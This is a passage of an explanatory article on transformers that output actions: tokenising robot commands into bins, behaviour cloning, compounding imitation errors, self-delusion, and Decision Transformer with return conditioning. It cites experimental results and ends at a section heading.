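# Transformers for actions and physical tasks: robots, chemistry, chip design and the risks

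## What does it mean for a transformer to produce actions instead of words?

A transformer is a neural network that predicts items in a sequence. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 to translate text, and almost every large language model now uses it. The items don't have to be words. Researchers have also trained transformers on image patches, button presses and motor commands, and some of these networks control robot arms. Other groups have an unmodified language model write instructions for laboratory equipment, or code that describes a computer chip. Both approaches are called AI that acts in the physical world, though they work quite differently.

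### Predicting the next token

A network can only work on numbers, so software called a tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens. It keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), splits "highest" into "high" and "est". Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network turns that number into a vector, a long row of values that training adjusts.

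The central operation is attention, which lets the vector for one token absorb information from other tokens. The network scores how relevant each of the other tokens is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the vectors in those proportions. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence. If "river" and "swimmer" stand nearby and get large weights, the vector for "bank" shifts towards the sense of a shore. In symbols,

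$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the token vectors. Multiplying Q by K gives the scores, the softmax function turns them into weights, V holds the content to mix, and dividing by the square root of d_k (the length of the vectors in K) keeps the scores from growing too large. A transformer that generates text also has a mask, which limits each token to the tokens before it.

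After many layers of this the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training compares that output with the token that really came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{correct next token} \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct token at every position.

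The first and largest round of training is pretraining. A modern language model is pretrained on trillions of tokens of general text, which takes months of computing for the big commercial models. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller dataset for a particular job, and typically takes minutes to hours, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

### Turning a movement into a token

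A motor command can take any value within its range, but a transformer's vocabulary is finite. The simplest way to turn commands into tokens is binning. If a robot joint accepts commands between −1 and 1, that range can be divided into 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255, each 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. The command 0.30 is 1.30 above the bottom of the range. Dividing 1.30 by the bin width gives 166.4, so the command falls in bin 166, and its token is 166. Decoding that token gives the middle of the bin, about 0.3008. The rounding error is at most half a bin, just under 0.004.

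Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, state the rule for any range from ℓ to u and any number of bins B. Counting bins from zero, it reads

$$z=\left\lfloor \frac{a-\ell}{\Delta} \right\rfloor,\qquad \hat a=\ell+\left(z+\tfrac12\right)\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\frac{u-\ell}{B}$$

where a is the command, z the token and â the decoded command. (They count from one, which would make 0.30 bin 167.)

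An arm needs several such numbers at every time step. Here is one step for an imaginary arm with six joints and a gripper:

| Part | Command | Token | Decoded command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint 1 | 0.30 | 166 | 0.301 |
| Joint 2 | −0.05 | 121 | −0.051 |
| Joint 3 | −0.62 | 48 | −0.621 |
| Joint 4 | 0.00 | 128 | 0.004 |
| Joint 5 | 0.00 | 128 | 0.004 |
| Joint 6 | 0.11 | 142 | 0.113 |
| Gripper | 1.00 | 255 | 0.996 |

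The network would output this step as the row 166 121 48 128 128 142 255. The formula gives 256 for the gripper, one more than the last bin, so the encoder clips it to 255. Zero lies on the border between two bins, so a command of zero is decoded as 0.004.

Real systems look much the same. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) adapts a language model to control a robot and gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as an example of a movement. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes a robot with 14 action values per step, each assigned to one of 256 bins between −1 and 1. Its model outputs five steps at once, which takes 70 tokens. Designers also have to choose where the range begins and ends. *OpenVLA* (2024) sets the limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded movements, so that a few extreme ones do not widen every bin. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) does the same for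 its six motion values in the first stage of training.

The loss formula treats the 256 bins as unrelated labels, just as it treats words, so it ignores the fact that bin 167 is next to bin 166. Yi and colleagues found that neighbouring bins end up with similar internal representations anyway, and that building the distances into the model by hand brought little extra benefit. The rounding doesn't seem to matter much either. If the full range stood for 10 centimetres of travel, the largest error would be 0.2 millimetres.

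Bins work better than predicting a single number when there is more than one good action. Suppose half of the recorded demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which runs into the obstacle. A network that outputs a probability for each bin can put half the probability on each side and almost none in the middle.

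*OAT* (2026) describes binning as the most common way to tokenise actions, but reports that a short run of movements can take hundreds of tokens, which slows both training and use. *FAST* (2025) reports a second problem. When a robot records its commands very often, each one is nearly identical to the last, and models trained on simple bins predict worse as the recording rate rises. This may be because a model can already get a low loss by copying the previous token, so training does little to make it learn about the task.

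Predicting all the tokens at once saves time, but the network may predict "left" for one part of the movement and "right" for the next. Partly for such reasons, most current robot models output continuous values, starting from random noise and refining it into a movement over several steps. Yi and colleagues dispute that this is necessary. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, bins with a similar step-by-step refinement succeeded 53.9% of the time, against 52.7% for the continuous version. In a single pass, bins succeeded only 27.1% of the time and continuous values 38.8%, but a technique that sharpens the network's predictions raised the figure for bins to 49.2%. How well bins work therefore depends a good deal on the method used to predict them, and the choice between tokens and continuous values is still open.

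### Policies, copying and reward

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an early robot transformer whose policy takes a written instruction and recent camera images and gives a probability for each possible action. The robot carries out an action drawn from those probabilities, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The robot then receives a reward of 1 if it did what the instruction asked and 0 if it did not. The goal is a policy with the highest average reward.

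One way to train the policy is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A physical robot would fail many times during this process, slowly and sometimes with damage. RT-1 used behaviour cloning instead. People demonstrate the task, the robot records the images and commands, and training lowers the negative log-probability of each recorded command. With binned commands, this is the next-token loss described above, with the demonstrator's movement as the correct next token.

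Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, made the correspondence explicit with Gato, a single transformer for text, images, video games and a robot arm. Text pieces take the numbers 0 to 31,999 in Gato's vocabulary, and continuous values such as joint torques take the next 1,024. The loss is a sum over the whole sequence with a switch on each term:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{l} m_l \log p(s_l \mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})$$

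Here s_l is the token at position l, and m_l is 1 if that token is text or a recorded action and 0 if it is an image patch or a sensor reading. Gato therefore learns which action follows a given observation, but it is not trained to predict what the camera will show afterwards.

Reward plays almost no part in this. It only filters the data, since RT-1's training set contains only successful episodes, and the loss measures only how closely the model's actions match the demonstrator's. That match is a poor guide to success. When Yi and colleagues compared their models' predictions with recorded movements held back from training, the size of the error was not consistently related to how often the robot finished the task.

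### How acting differs from writing

A policy's output changes its next input. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this breaks the standard statistical learning assumption that examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. The same is true of text to some extent, since each word a language model generates is added to the input for the next, but that new input is just the old one plus a known token. A robot's next input depends on how the physical world responds to its action. If a cup slips or rolls out of view, the camera may show a scene that no demonstrator ever recorded, which makes another mistake more likely.

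Delays matter more when a transformer controls a robot than when it chats with a user, because the robot must either keep moving on an outdated picture of the world or stop and wait. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives timings for π0, a robot model with 3 billion parameters that is meant to produce 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. On a strong consumer graphics card, the model needs 46 milliseconds just to process its input, before it begins to generate a movement. A version of OpenVLA that other researchers had optimised for speed still took 321 milliseconds, enough time for sixteen commands at that rate.

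The usual remedy is to have the model predict a short run of future movements, called an action chunk, which the robot then carries out. This gives the model more time to compute, but the robot carries out the later movements without using newer images to correct them. Consecutive chunks can also conflict, for example if one would take the robot above an obstacle and the next would take it below. Black and colleagues compute the next chunk while the current one is still running. Their method holds fixed the movements that the robot will have made by the time the new chunk is ready, and generates the rest to be consistent with them. With this method, a robot could strike a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds. The method largely keeps the delay from disrupting the robot's movements, but the new chunk is still based on an image from before the computation began.

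Finally, some physical errors can't be undone the way a writer can delete a bad sentence. Small errors in a robot's control can end in collisions and dropped objects. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that estimates how likely such a hazard is and how soon it will come, and the arm retreats to a recent safe position when the risk is high. In the paper's tests, this cut hazards by roughly 70% without lowering task success. The arm has to retreat early, though, because moving it back can't repair something that has already broken. A robot can also cause damage while completing its task correctly. In an example from *SafeStage* (2026), a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle is leaning on the can and falls when the can moves. A test that checks only whether the can reached the plate would count this as a success.

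### Moving directly or calling tools

The models described so far output movements directly. In the other arrangement, a language model still writes text, but some of that text is code or commands for other software. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, defines an agent in this sense as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An ordinary program around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, runs the loop. It sends the model's command to the tool, returns the result as new text, and prompts the model for the next step. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own use of tools. It calls a system a "workflow" when a programmer has fixed the order of steps beforehand.

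In a chemistry laboratory, the model might write a script for a machine that dispenses liquids, wait for the measurement, and choose the next experiment. The machine's control software, not the model, computes how the pipette moves. In chip design, the model might write code for a circuit, run a simulator, read the error messages, and revise the code.

Robots that handle objects mostly use direct output, while laboratories and chip designers mostly use agents. Agents suit laboratories and chip design because the machines and software already accept written commands and can usually wait a minute for the next one. No ready-made command exists for picking up an unfamiliar cup from a cluttered table. Earlier robot systems used a language model to choose skills such as "pick" and "place" from a menu, and separate controllers carried them out. Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 because those controllers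 didn't benefit from what the language model had learned on the web. Some robots now combine the two approaches, pairing a large, slow model that plans with a small, fast one that controls movement.

The two arrangements also require different evidence and different supervision. When an agent runs a good experiment, we learn that a text model can operate equipment that people have already automated, but we learn little about whether a transformer can learn to control movement. A person can read a twenty-line script before the machine runs it, but can't read fifty rows of joint commands a second, so any check on those commands has to be automatic.

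## Why expect a method built for text to work on movement, molecules and circuits?

A transformer has almost nothing built into it that is specific to language. This is the main reason to expect it to work on other things, and the full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can write movements, molecules and circuits as sequences of tokens.
2. A transformer that learns to predict the next token picks up the patterns in a sequence, whatever its tokens stand for.
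3. Enough recordings of skilled work exist to learn from.
4. A model that can predict what a skilled person would do next can do the work itself.

If all of this is true, a transformer trained on the right data should be able to move a robot arm, propose a molecule or lay out a circuit.

Movements, molecules and circuits can all be written as sequences. Binning turns movements into series of discrete values, chemists have long written molecules as strings of characters, and engineers describe circuits in code. Recorded examples are harder to get, at least for robots, which have produced far less data than people have produced text. But the argument mostly depends on whether the method works for any kind of sequence, and on whether prediction is enough for action.

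Supporters often appeal to the "bitter lesson" of Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher who observed that general methods which exploit more computation have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence, points out that a general method won't necessarily succeed when given more computation. A plain fully connected network is also a general method, but no amount of computation makes it do what a transformer does. The essay's author added a note in 2023 telling readers not to assume that its views still stand, but this point doesn't depend on the rest of the essay. We have to find out by experiment whether transformers suit movement or molecules.

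### Four different claims

"Transformers work for robots" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The architecture transfers | A transformer that learns the new task from scratch beats other kinds of network on the same data |
| The training objective transfers | A model that has only learned to predict recorded actions completes the task when it acts on its own |
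| Weights learned from text help elsewhere | A model pretrained on text beats an identical one with random starting weights, and also one pretrained on something other than language |
| A text model can operate a field's existing tools | An agent gets correct results from real software or machines, with a record of what people did for it |

Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a transformer could be well suited to producing a robot's joint commands even if pretraining on Wikipedia didn't help. The claim about tools requires the least change to the model, which still writes text, and the evidence for it has to come from laboratories and chip design. Researchers have most directly tested the claim that weights trained on text help with other tasks, and the results are mixed.

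### From text to pictures and proteins

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) started with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. They froze its attention layers and the layers between them that process each token separately. They then trained only the input and output layers, the position markers and some scaling values, which together made up less than 0.1% of the parameters. They did this for seven tasks: two puzzles with strings of bits, nested list operations (ListOps), recognizing handwritten digits, classifying small photographs in two formats, and predicting how a protein folds. Tokens could only exchange information through attention learned from text, so good results would suggest that text had taught the network something general.

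The frozen model did about as well as transformers trained entirely on the new task. It scored 38.4% on ListOps against their 38%, and 12.7% on protein folds against their 9%.

The comparisons with random weights are more informative. A frozen transformer with random weights scored 34.3% on ListOps and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, the photograph task. An untrained LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored only 16.7% and 43.5%, even after Lu and colleagues gave it several of the transformer's other features. Replacing the transformer's random weights with ones trained on text added 4.1 points on ListOps and 6.5 on CIFAR-10. So most of the gain over the LSTM came from the architecture. Some of the rest may have little to do with language either. Random weights that matched the average and spread of GPT-2's in each layer scored 37.4% on ListOps, though they did worse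 than ordinary random weights on CIFAR-10.

The headline result did not survive for long. Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is during training, for nearly all their tasks. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates and three runs for each setting. They also fixed an error in the code that cut off long ListOps sequences. Their test accuracies, in per cent, were:

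| Starting weights | Layers trained | ListOps | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A few | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text | A few | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random | All | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text | All | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Freezing the model now hurt performance on every task. When all layers were trained, starting from text weights gave a clear advantage on the pixel version of CIFAR-10, a very small one on digits, and none on the other two tasks. Rothermel and colleagues left out the protein task because the released code didn't support it, so their correction doesn't cover the only test that involved molecules. Three years later, *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (2024) still treated the idea that a pretrained model can encode any kind of data as an assumption that needed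 testing.

### From Wikipedia to walking

None of those tasks involved acting. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) tested whether weights learned from text could be used for movement. They used the Decision Transformer, a model that learns from recorded attempts and predicts each action from what came before and the reward still to come. They pretrained a network of the same size, ChibiT, on Wikipedia articles for six hours, then trained it on recordings of three simulated figures that run, hop or walk.

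On a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance, ChibiT averaged 78.3 and GPT-2 averaged 80.1 after the same training, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer without pretraining. Pretraining also cut the training time for the walking figure from 3 hours 14 minutes to 43 minutes. Freezing the weights hurt performance here too, lowering ChibiT's score for the hopping figure from 82.1 to 57.7. Reid and colleagues foresaw a time when "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL", meaning reinforcement learning from recordings alone.

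A similar model pretrained on images, pixel by pixel, averaged just 3.7. Reid and colleagues suggested that language and movement share a natural order in time that an image lacks. Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, suggests that the image model failed partly because it produced very large training signals, which the software then clipped. Takagi also found that the text-pretrained model learned efficiently even when it couldn't see any earlier steps, which is hard to explain if its advantage comes from following a sequence.

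The most damaging test replaced Wikipedia with nonsense. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a simple program that draws each token at random from 100 possibilities, with odds that depend only on the token before. Over 12 sets of recordings and 20 runs for each, the Decision Transformer averaged 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the random tokens. The random version also needed a quarter as many pretraining updates. Giving the sequences a longer memory did not improve the result, and even tokens drawn with no pattern at all did at least as well as Wikipedia. (These scores come from the end of training, whereas Reid and colleagues reported the best moment, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.)

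Text may still be useful to robots that follow instructions or recognise objects. A simulated walker does neither, so it has no use for what words mean. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022), a survey, cites another study in which language-model weights helped policies cope with new combinations of tasks. But the evidence that language itself helps with plain control of a body is weak.

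### Movement as a pattern to complete

In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) put sequences of numbers into a language model's prompt and had it continue them, without any further training. On ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, the best model solved 85 of 800. When they replaced the digits with tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, it still solved about 44. Memorised answers would help little with the random tokens, so the model must have been completing at least some of the patterns from the prompt alone.

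The researchers then recorded a robot arm's position while a person guided it through a sweeping motion, taking about three readings a second as whole numbers from 0 to 100. The model received the first two thirds of the recording and had to predict the rest. Larger models generally did better.

In CartPole, a standard exercise, a simulated cart has to move left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The models received a prompt with earlier attempts, their rewards and a request for an attempt with a higher reward. After 100 episodes of random moves, the models kept the pole up for longer on average over the next 100 without any change to their weights, and one of them found a back-and-forth motion that balanced it.

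This is a long way from a usable controller. CartPole needs only a choice between two actions, but a robot arm needs several precise numbers at every step, and the model has to generate each one separately. Mirchandani and colleagues name latency, computing cost and limited prompt length as obstacles, and consider the method unsuitable outside constrained laboratory settings. Language models have since become much better at the puzzles, but that does not reduce latency. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), gives that model 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, as the benchmark is now called, though the two scores may not cover the same problems.

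A forum discussion from April 2023 gives some idea of what people expected at the time. Someone asked whether a transformer trained on a large library of human movements could control a humanoid robot. They doubted that it could drive the motors directly, because human and robot bodies differ so much, but thought it might improve planning and error correction. One person replied that reinforcement learning scales more or less like the rest of deep learning. Another pointed to Action Chunking with Transformers, in which two fairly cheap robot arms had learned fine manipulation from about 15 minutes of demonstrations. The doubt about motors now looks too pessimistic, because developers avoided this problem by recording the robots themselves. Error correction has turned out to be harder than driving the motors.

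### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy trained by behaviour cloning acts differently from the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator met, and a task takes T steps. If each error spoiled only one step, there would be εT bad steps on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number can grow with εT² instead.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why with a robot that never finds its way back after a mistake. The chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and it then loses every step from t to the end. The expected loss is therefore

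$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

If T = 50 and ε = 0.001, the expected number of bad steps without compounding is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. The compounding bound is 0.001 × 50² = 2.5, fifty times as many. The actual sum is lower, about 1.25, because the first error often comes late and leaves fewer steps to go wrong.

For a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a loss of 2.5 steps in 50 happens within one second. Over ten seconds, the loss grows to about 107 steps out of 500, compared with 0.5 if errors did not compound. This compounding is the main objection to the idea that good prediction is enough for good action.

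That is a worst case, though. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a milder result for cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that language models use. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's need only grow in proportion to T. The proof compares whole runs of the policy and the expert, whereas the older argument adds up errors step by step. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap once the rewards were on a common scale. A simplified test on text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

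Robots meet only some of the proof's conditions. The policy must share its parameters across time steps, which a transformer does. The network must also be able to reproduce the expert exactly, and the expert must respond to the same situation in the same way every time. People don't, and Foster and colleagues show that growth with T² is sometimes unavoidable when the expert's responses vary. A human demonstrator may also rely on things the robot's cameras don't show.

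### When a model treats its own action as evidence

That last difficulty can cause a separate kind of error, which more demonstrations of the same sort would not remove. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of this expert learns, correctly, that the opened box always contains the prize.

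Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks either box with probability one half. But in its training data the choice of box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1, so after picking box 1 it predicts a prize with certainty. The right answer is still one half:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{box 1 opened})=1,\qquad P(\text{prize in 1}\mid do(\text{open box 1}))=\tfrac12$$

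The "do" marks an action that the model itself chose, so the action is not evidence of where the prize was beforehand. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence "self-delusion". A robot could make this mistake if, for example, its demonstrators could feel whether a lid was loose and lifted only loose ones. Without a sense of touch, the robot might begin to lift a lid and then continue as if the lid had to be loose.

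The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and only the world's responses as evidence. That requires knowing what caused what in the recordings, which the recordings alone may not reveal. The problem disappears when the model can observe everything the expert acted on, and it shrinks when the observations are detailed enough to reveal the missing fact. Cameras and written instructions therefore help, but they don't reveal an object's weight or friction before the robot touches it. Asking a model for a high reward can mislead it in the same way, because the request acts as false evidence that the situation is favourable.

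### What can be done about it

One answer is to collect demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method, the learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. DAgger beat earlier methods in tests on a driving game and Super Mario Bros.

DAgger helps more when a mistake can be corrected. Foster and colleagues measure this with μ, the most a single wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's total error grows with μT. If a robot drops a sponge and can pick it up again, μ is small and the error grows only linearly with T. If it drops a glass, μ can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, a method that consults an expert can't improve on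 plain cloning in the worst case.

If the policy covers the same 50 steps in chunks of ten actions, it makes five decisions instead of 50. With an error rate of 0.001 per chunk, the bound falls to 0.001 × 5² = 0.025 bad chunks, or 0.25 bad steps. But ten movements are harder to predict than one, and if the error rate per chunk is ten times as high, the bound is back at 2.5 bad steps. Chunking lowers the bound only when the error rate grows more slowly than the chunk length, which is plausible for smooth movements and less so when something might slip.

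Training with reward is a third solution, because a policy that practises makes its own mistakes and learns from their consequences. Standard reinforcement learning also avoids self-delusion, since it treats actions as choices made from outside the model of the world. However, somebody has to define the reward, and the robot has to fail many times while it practises.

The same calculation applies to agents that use tools, but over fewer steps. For 20 tool calls with a 1% error rate, the bound is 4 bad calls, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound. When a circuit simulator returns an error message, the model may be able to recover, which makes the lower figure more realistic. But a machine that dispenses the wrong liquid may not report an error.

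## What did the first action-predicting transformers show?

Before 2021, researchers used transformers in reinforcement learning mainly as parts of systems that otherwise learned in the traditional way. In 2021, two groups with members at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer, which replaced most of the traditional methods with next-token prediction. In 2022, DeepMind trained Gato, a single network for games, robots and text, and a company called Adept presented ACT-1, which operated a web browser.

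Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer both learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions during training. Many of the recordings are mediocre, so a policy that copies all of them will be mediocre too. The usual way to do better is to estimate the total reward likely to follow each action, called the action's value. The estimate for one step builds on the estimate for the next, a technique known as dynamic programming. One of the best methods of this kind in 2021 was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain.

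### Asking for a score

Decision Transformer does without value estimates. Its developers label every step of a recording with the reward that was still to come in that recording, called the return-to-go:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

If a recording of four steps has the rewards 0, 2, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 5, 3 and 3. The whole recording then becomes the sequence

$$(5,\,s_1,\,a_1,\;\;5,\,s_2,\,a_2,\;\;3,\,s_3,\,a_3,\;\;3,\,s_4,\,a_4)$$

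with three items for each step: the return-to-go, the state s (what the system observes) and the action a. The transformer learns to predict each action from the items before it, including the return-to-go. To use the model, a person enters the return they want. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just earned from that target and asks for the next action. This is called return conditioning.

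Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared Decision Transformer with CQL and behaviour cloning on four Atari games, simulated bodies from the OpenAI Gym collection, and a grid puzzle called Key-to-Door.

| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Atari, Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Atari, Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Atari, Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
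| Gym, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 recordings | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 recordings | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

A score of 100 equals a professional player's score on Atari and an expert policy's score on Gym. The Key-to-Door figures are success rates.

The Atari results are mixed, and the Breakout score varied widely over only three training runs. Decision Transformer's lead over CQL on the Gym tasks depends on which CQL scores are used. Chen and colleagues took theirs from the original CQL paper. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021), which introduced Trajectory Transformer, gives CQL an average of 77.6 on the same nine kinds of dataset, above Decision Transformer's unchanged 74.7. CQL's score on one set of recordings of the hopping figure rises from 48.6 to 95.0. A newer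 version of the datasets probably explains the difference in CQL's scores.

Key-to-Door gives clearer evidence. The player passes through a room with a key, an empty room, and a room with a door, and earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. The recordings contain only random moves. CQL has to pass the value of the key back one step at a time through the empty room, and mostly fails. Decision Transformer doesn't need to, because the final result is attached to every step. It is also much less sensitive than CQL to delayed rewards on Gym. When Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of an episode, CQL's score for the hopping figure on the best recordings fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3.

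A much simpler method did about as well on some of these tests. Chen and colleagues also trained a policy to copy only the best 10% of the Gym recordings, ranked by total reward. It averaged 56.7 over eight datasets, compared with 56.1 for Decision Transformer. On Key-to-Door, copying only the successful recordings gave 69.9% and 95.1%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating good runs from bad ones. But on Atari, Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available data, so the best tenth left very little to copy. A policy trained on it scored 2.5 on Pong, compared with 106.1 for Decision Transformer. When recordings are scarce, a model can apparently learn something useful from bad ones too, as long as they are labelled as bad.

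### How luck misleads the model

Return conditioning assumes that an action which preceded a high return is a good way to get one. That can fail badly when chance is involved. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write out what the model learns from unlimited data:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

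Here g is the requested return, β is how often the recordings contain the action in that state, and the fraction measures how much more common the return g is after that action than in general.

Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 5. Out of 1,000 recordings, 500 contain the gamble and 500 the safe action. About 50 of the gambles pay 10, and none of the safe actions do. If we ask for a return of 10, the formula gives

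$$\pi(\text{gamble}\mid 10)=0.5\times\frac{0.1}{0.05}=1$$

so the model always gambles. The average result is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, which is 13 points worse than the safe action. A million recordings would lead to the same choice, because the proportions would stay the same.

Asking for 5 would solve the problem here, but sometimes no request works. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an action either wins 1 point or gets nothing, so the model can only be asked for a win or a loss. To put numbers on it, suppose action A wins 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the recordings, while action B wins 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Wins with A make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of all recordings, and wins with B make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that is asked for a win therefore chooses each action half the time and wins 50% of its attempts. Always choosing A would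 win 90%.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the request:

$$\text{shortfall}\le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

H is the number of steps, ε is the chance that the world departs from its usual response at any step, and α is the share of recordings that reach the requested return. The proof assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1. With 50 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.001 × 12 × 2,500 = 30 points out of a possible 50, so it guarantees very little. If the world is perfectly predictable, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. This helps to explain why the early results looked so good. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that Atari games and simulated walkers are deterministic or nearly so.

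Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER. One network sorts the recordings into clusters, and another uses the cluster to predict how the world will respond. Training penalises the first network whenever knowing the cluster improves the prediction, so the clusters come to reflect the player's actions rather than its luck. ESPER then replaces each recording's return with the average for its cluster. In the example above, every gamble would be labelled −8 and every safe action 5. The highest return anyone could sensibly request would be 5, and the model would choose the safe action.

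On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, compared with 0.80 for ordinary return conditioning and 0.61 for CQL. On the number puzzle 2048, the same methods scored 0.81, 0.57 and 0.70. The benefit of using a transformer varied by task. Paster and colleagues found that a plain network performed well on these tasks without one. On Atari, Chen and colleagues had found that a plain network did worse, and that cutting the transformer's memory to a single step reduced the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5.

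### Joining parts of different recordings

Return conditioning has another weakness that has nothing to do with chance. Imagine three recordings of a household robot:

- It goes from the hall to the kitchen and then into a cupboard, and earns 0 points.
- It goes from the hall to the study and earns 2 points.
- It goes from the garden to the kitchen and then to its charger, and earns 10 points.

A robot that starts in the hall should go to the kitchen and then to the charger. No single recording contains this route, but parts of two recordings do, and joining them is called stitching. Dynamic programming can do this by learning from the third recording that the kitchen can lead to 10 points, then raising its estimate for walking from the hall to the kitchen. A return-conditioned model has only the totals of whole recordings. The best total from the hall is 2, for a route to the study, so the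 model has to extrapolate if we ask for 10.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return conditioning can't in general stitch together parts of different trajectories, even with unlimited data. The effect is easy to see on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. In Janner and colleagues' comparison, Decision Transformer scored 59.2 in the smallest maze and 0 in all the larger ones. Implicit Q-learning, which uses dynamic programming, averaged 63.2 across all the mazes.

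Researchers still use return conditioning and are trying to improve it. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets a designer specify more than one objective by requesting several returns at once. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) addresses the method's weaknesses. The developers of RT-1 took a simpler approach and copied successful demonstrations, much as Chen and colleagues did when they copied only the best recordings.

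### Planning with predictions
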